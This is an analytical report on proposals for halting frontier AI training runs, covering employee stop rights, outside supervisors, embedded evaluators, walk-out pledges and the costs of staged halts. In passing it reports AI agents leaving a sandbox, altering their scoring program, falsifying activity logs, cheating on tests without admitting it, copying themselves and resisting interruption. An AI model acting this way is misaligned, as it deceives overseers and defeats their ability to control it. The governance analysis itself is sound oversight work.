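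The employee would give the halt instruction to a contact person, a post that senior staff hold in rotation, and nobody else would have to agree. While on duty, the contact person would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Refineries, by contrast, give shutdown authority to the operator who knows the unit best. This separation from the model seems sensible, but a contact person who knows little about the run can't judge the request, so the arrangement probably works only if they carry it out without debate. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't explain what happens if the contact person refuses or is asleep.

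A longer halt needs more senior approval:

1. The employee halts the run.
2. Within the hour, the employee sends a written justification to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams.
3. If the threat seems credible, it goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt.

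To resume, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than today's. A halt that began with one engineer's worry could therefore last a very long time, which gives everyone below the board a reason to resolve the concern quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty fixes because they can reinforce the bad behavior.

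Warnings would have to travel fast. One precedent is CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

To protect employees, Hastings-Woodhouse relies on stronger whistleblower law and a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative can speak for an anonymous objector. But someone who halts a run can hardly stay anonymous, because the contact person would know who asked.

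Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota's andon cord as a precedent and says it stops production automatically, although pulling it first calls a team leader. The proposed halt would instead stop the run before anyone investigates. That makes sense if the run could do harm in the meantime and pausing it for an hour would lose little.

A private lab could copy the first hour of this scheme without a new law. The later stages are harder to copy because the project's board would get its authority from Congress and would not have to worry about a competing American company.

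### An outside supervisor with a short list of stops

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving halt authority to people who don't work for the lab. A supervisory team would sit inside each lab with the same access as employees. The labs would pay for the team through a pooled fund run by an independent body, so no lab could stop paying a supervisor it disliked. The person with the authority to order a halt would not report to the chief executive.

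The supervisor could stop three things:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, a sealed test environment.

A concern would first go to a named senior person in the lab, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The contract with the lab would have to specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, a fast appeal for the lab, and a published record of every override.

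All three listed items are permissions to begin something, so this power is closer to withholding a permit than to stop-work authority. As written, it doesn't clearly cover a run that becomes alarming partway through. It might not have covered the July 2026 incident either, since nobody at OpenAI gave the agents permission to leave their sandbox.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that a stop works. A lab would have to show that someone had used the power or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither had happened. They cite Credit Suisse as a warning. The Swiss bank regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A drill would show whether the stop mechanism works, but not whether a supervisor would be willing to use it against a lab's wishes.

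For now, they ask labs only to publish who holds each power and who can override it. The supervisor's stop would come later, first by contract and eventually by law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in labs adopting such reviews.

An ordinary employee would not have the authority to halt work but could raise a concern with someone who did. The supervisor would keep objectors' names out of the public record, so a junior researcher could object at less personal risk.

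### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to a weaker arrangement in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside the lab with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. The essay gives them no power to halt anything, and Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training.

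The first team comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. This gives the company being evaluated some influence over what the public learns, though some redaction is reasonable because a report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

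Giving external evaluators better access would address a real problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if labs agree, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

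In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five principles: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside testing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators could then supply the evidence, while an official would have the authority to halt training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, although *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the essay also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

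### A walk-out and a petition

In May 2026 a forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a collective version of the right to refuse. Researchers would pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab signed the pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify where each signer worked, publish running totals without naming the labs, and keep the signers' names secret unless the pledge took effect.

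The condition addresses the fear of acting alone, because nobody risks a job unless many others do the same, and no lab loses staff while its rivals carry on. But every lab has to reach *N*, so a single workforce that stays loyal to its employer can block the plan. The post's provisional list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where walking out could have worse consequences than dismissal. Signers in the United States would also have little protection, because labor law mainly covers joint protests over employees' own working conditions.

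A later petition, "Pacing the Frontier", gives a rough idea of how many might sign the pledge. It had 1,224 signatures a day after it was published in July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces its text and an early count by employer: 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab. That was about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. xAI was missing from the count. If one signer in ten were also willing to walk out, that would be about 55, 35 and 20 people. Losing them would barely affect those three labs, unless the 20 were very senior, and the pledge would fail anyway without xAI.

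The petition asks the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that could slow automated AI development at every leading lab. It doesn't call for a slowdown now or ask for an employee halt right. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Meta's chief scientist among the signers. Amodei can already halt training at Anthropic, but he has no way to slow other labs. A tool for slowing every lab could work very well and still give a worried engineer no way to stop a particular training run.

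*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research group GovAI, proposes that if tests find dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, that developer and others doing similar work should all pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That statement was easy to agree with because respondents didn't have to agree on which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

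| Proposal | Who may stop? | What may they stop? | On what evidence? | Who may restart? | What protects them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum suggestion | Any employee | Work they think unsafe | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical employee, through a contact person | A training run | Suspicion of an extreme and imminent risk | The board, unless staff resolve the concern first | Whistleblower law and a channel for dissent |
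| Rosenbacke and colleagues | An outside supervisor | Large new runs, releases, agents leaving a sandbox | For the contract to settle | For the contract to settle; the lab could appeal | Outside funding; the lab cannot dismiss the supervisor |
| Embedded evaluators | None of the evaluators | Nothing | They report what they find | The lab | Financial independence |
| Walk-out pledge | *N* employees at every lab | Their own capability work | Enough signatures | Each signer, after *K* months | Secrecy until the pledge takes effect |

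### Perez's four dimensions of stopping

Perez divides any arrangement for stopping a machine into four dimensions:

- **Technical affordances:** what anyone can physically interrupt, where, how fast and with what side effects.
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop what, and over whose objection.
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in deciding whether there is a danger.

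Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is strong on authority and standing, because a junior engineer's suspicion is enough to justify the first hour of a halt. Embedded evaluators gain standing, because the lab and the public will probably take METR's findings seriously, but they gain no authority to order a halt. Nearly every proposal is vague about what should trigger one.

There is little law on any of the four. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, covering the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding stopping requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. It also requires those who use such systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but doesn't make clear who may order a suspension. Korea's law provides for an emergency shutdown only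 when an agency requests one. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. Perez also found nothing in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks about halting a model that is already running.

Perez's proposals concentrate on technical means of stopping AI agents and on public authority. Operators would have a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at each place where someone could halt it. In an emergency, the government could order a stop at the level of infrastructure, such as cloud computing. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. Perez also proposes fallbacks, expecting that stops will sometimes fail because an AI agent is the only machine in the comparison that can work against its own off-switch.

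### Where the analogy holds

How well these powers suit an AI lab depends on the danger and on what happens when the work stops.

Workers use halt rights most readily against hazards that are easy to see, such as a missing harness. Most dangers in a model are more like the thinning pipe at Richmond, where nobody could judge the wall by looking at it. Unlike a pipe, an AI agent can also tamper with the evidence used to check it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them in July and falsified their own activity logs. Perez cites British government tests in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a run is safe. A halt right would work best for signs that are still easy to recognize, such as an agent outside its sandbox, a monitor that someone has switched off or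 an unexplained server crash.

An offshore worker who stops a bad lift may be saving their own life. The victims of a dangerous AI model would mostly be strangers, so the two-threshold model predicts that lab staff will be more reluctant to stop work than rig workers. Many lab staff also own shares in the company and would lose a little money from any delay. Conscience partly offsets this, and is presumably stronger than usual in people who chose to work on safety. But a lab shouldn't assume that its employees will stop work as readily as people who are in danger themselves.

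Pausing a training run is safer than shutting down a refinery, because it carries no risk of explosion. The computers regularly save copies of the model, so the run can continue from the last one. This mostly removes the best reason for limiting shutdown authority to qualified operators. Stopping a model that hospitals rely on is riskier, and halting a run doesn't stop an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere. Perez describes work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to avoid or seek interruptions. This shouldn't be a problem if engineers freeze the whole run and resume it from the same point, because the interruption then doesn't affect the training.

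Short halts are most useful for dangers that develop over hours or days and that a quick check can confirm. Hastings-Woodhouse does not rule out an AI system improving itself enormously within hours or even minutes, though she calls this speculative. People would be too slow to stop that, so a lab would need automatic shutdowns like those on a reactor. The July incident, by contrast, built up over about two months. After a one-hour halt in May, engineers would probably have found nothing conclusive and restarted.

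If one AI lab pauses because a capability is too dangerous for anyone to have, a rival may develop it a few months later. Toyota doesn't face this problem when it stops a line to fix a loose seatbelt. Axios describes a consensus among AI developers that no single lab can slow down alone. What rivals do matters less when the danger comes from one lab's own system, such as an agent attacking outside computers or weights that someone could steal, because a halt at that lab removes the danger.

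The remaining difference is cost, which depends very much on how long the halt lasts.

### What a staged halt would cost

Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Halting it costs $200,000 for an hour and about $67 million for two weeks. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost roughly $2 an hour in 2025. Newer chips cost more, and the labs' own contracts are mostly private, so the table also shows an illustrative price of $6. The stages loosely follow Hastings-Woodhouse, but the six-hour limit for the second is invented. The last column assumes that a timely halt would avoid a $1 billion loss.

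| Length of halt | Who approves it | Cost at $2 | Cost at $6 | Chance of real danger that justifies it, at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Any technical employee | $200,000 | $600,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 6 hours | Compliance and risk monitoring teams | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | About 1 in 830 |
| 2 weeks | The board | $67 million | $202 million | About 1 in 15 |

The last column is the cost of the halt divided by the loss it avoids. This ratio is a reason to require stronger evidence as the halt goes on. An engineer's odd feeling about a log is enough to justify an hour's halt, but a board should want much stronger evidence before accepting a two-week one.

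The first hour of a halt avoids the loss only if someone finds the danger in that time. If a check has a 10% chance of finding a real danger within the hour, the threshold rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, which is still low. A lab would get more out of its halts by preparing the checks in advance, so that staff don't spend the hour deciding what to look at.

Suppose employees halt such runs 50 times a year, and 45 of the halts end within an hour, four last six hours, and one lasts two weeks. At the $2 rate, the halts cost $81 million in total, including $67 million for the two-week halt. If every halt lasted two weeks, they would cost $3.4 billion and take up 100 weeks. Most of the expense comes from senior people's decision to prolong a halt, so a lab could let junior staff start one without giving them control over much money.

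These sums leave out some large costs. Halting a run discards any training done since the last saved copy, and engineers may need hours to get 100,000 chips working together again. A later release also delays revenue, and a rival might permanently win over customers. If a two-week delay costs $500 million in sales, the chips account for only about 12% of the total cost.

The estimates also overstate some costs. When a lab halts a training run, it can often use the chips to train another model or answer customers' questions. A lab that owns its chips pays no rent, although it still loses the use of them if they sit idle.

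### Sabotage, false alarms and honest disagreement

A spy or a disgruntled employee could halt a run out of malice. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this risk seriously and expects that requiring senior approval for halts longer than an hour would limit it. At $2 per chip-hour, someone who halted a 100,000-chip run for an hour every day would cost the lab $73 million in a year, but colleagues would become suspicious long before then. A lab could also require a second person's support for another halt over the same concern. An insider can usually do far more damage by stealing the weights, which doesn't require drawing anyone's attention.

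Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a more cautious alternative, in which employees would request a halt and the compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review the request within a short time. This would prevent most sabotage, but the run would continue during the review. The approach seems good enough if dangers take days to develop, but a poor choice if they take minutes.

The main problem with false stops is that people get used to them. After 40 harmless halts, the team checking the 41st may only glance at the logs before restarting. The false stops themselves are a weaker objection, because a low threshold is meant to produce many of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise against treating the number of stops as a score, since a high count could mean careful supervision or poor planning. They think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged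 them.

Disagreement about risk is a much more serious problem. A rigger and a foreman may argue about one load, but they both know roughly how a crane works and agree that dropping the load would be bad. AI researchers disagree about whether their work as a whole is safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Someone who believes that could see every large training run as an extreme risk and halt each one in good faith, while a colleague who thinks the danger is negligible would never halt anything.

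A halt right can't settle whether a lab should train a given kind of model at all, and it would not last long if employees used it to try. The employee should have to point to something new about the particular run, such as an unexpected ability, a strange message or a failed safeguard. Someone who objects to training such models at all can take that objection to the board, a regulator or the public. This rule would exclude some people who turn out to be right about the larger question. It would also depend on managers acting in good faith, since a manager could always claim that an odd result was nothing new.

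When employees' estimates differ, Hastings-Woodhouse expects an organization's incentives to favor the less cautious ones. The power to call a short halt helps counter this by giving the more cautious employees an hour in which others have to look at the evidence.

### Rivals, hiring and blame

None of these proposals would let one employee stop a lab for months. The fear of losing ground to competitors is a good argument against a stop that long, but a stop of an hour or a day is trivial in a race between companies. For longer stops, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the contracts take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, much as a treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. This keeps the first lab to sign from being bound alone, but it could also give labs an excuse to wait forever, and labs that never sign could still race ahead.

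A lab that expects trouble from cautious employees could stop hiring them, which would weaken the halt right without changing its written terms. If 20 people see a warning sign and each has a 10% chance of acting, as in the earlier example of bystanders, the chance that at least one halts the run is 88%. If the lab hires people who each have only a 1% chance of acting, that figure falls to 18%.

A rule against this would be hard to enforce, because a lab can always say it preferred another candidate. An outside supervisor helps, since the lab doesn't choose that person. Recruiting may also create some pressure in the other direction. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious reason to believe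 this, but labs do compete for a limited number of researchers, and a credible halt right might attract good ones.

Halt rights can also shift blame from managers to workers. The Chemical Safety Board criticized managers who relied on workers to stop a badly planned job, and managers at an AI lab could rely on engineers in the same way. If a model caused a disaster, the company could point out that any of 300 engineers had been free to halt the run. The most junior engineers would be the easiest to blame, even though they would have had the least information.

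One remedy is to give ordinary employees the right to halt work, but not the duty that the offshore oil rule imposes. Senior people would keep the duty to decide whether a run is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would require a supermajority of the board to approve each major step, including the start of training and the first internal use of a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording by name who approved each important decision and who overrode any warning.

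Putting names on decisions has its own risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that people with too much at stake personally will choose whatever is easiest to defend. An executive in that position might approve nothing, or collect enough favorable reports to look careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, even if the result was bad. An engineer who halted a run for an hour, gave a reason and turned out to be wrong would deserve the same treatment.
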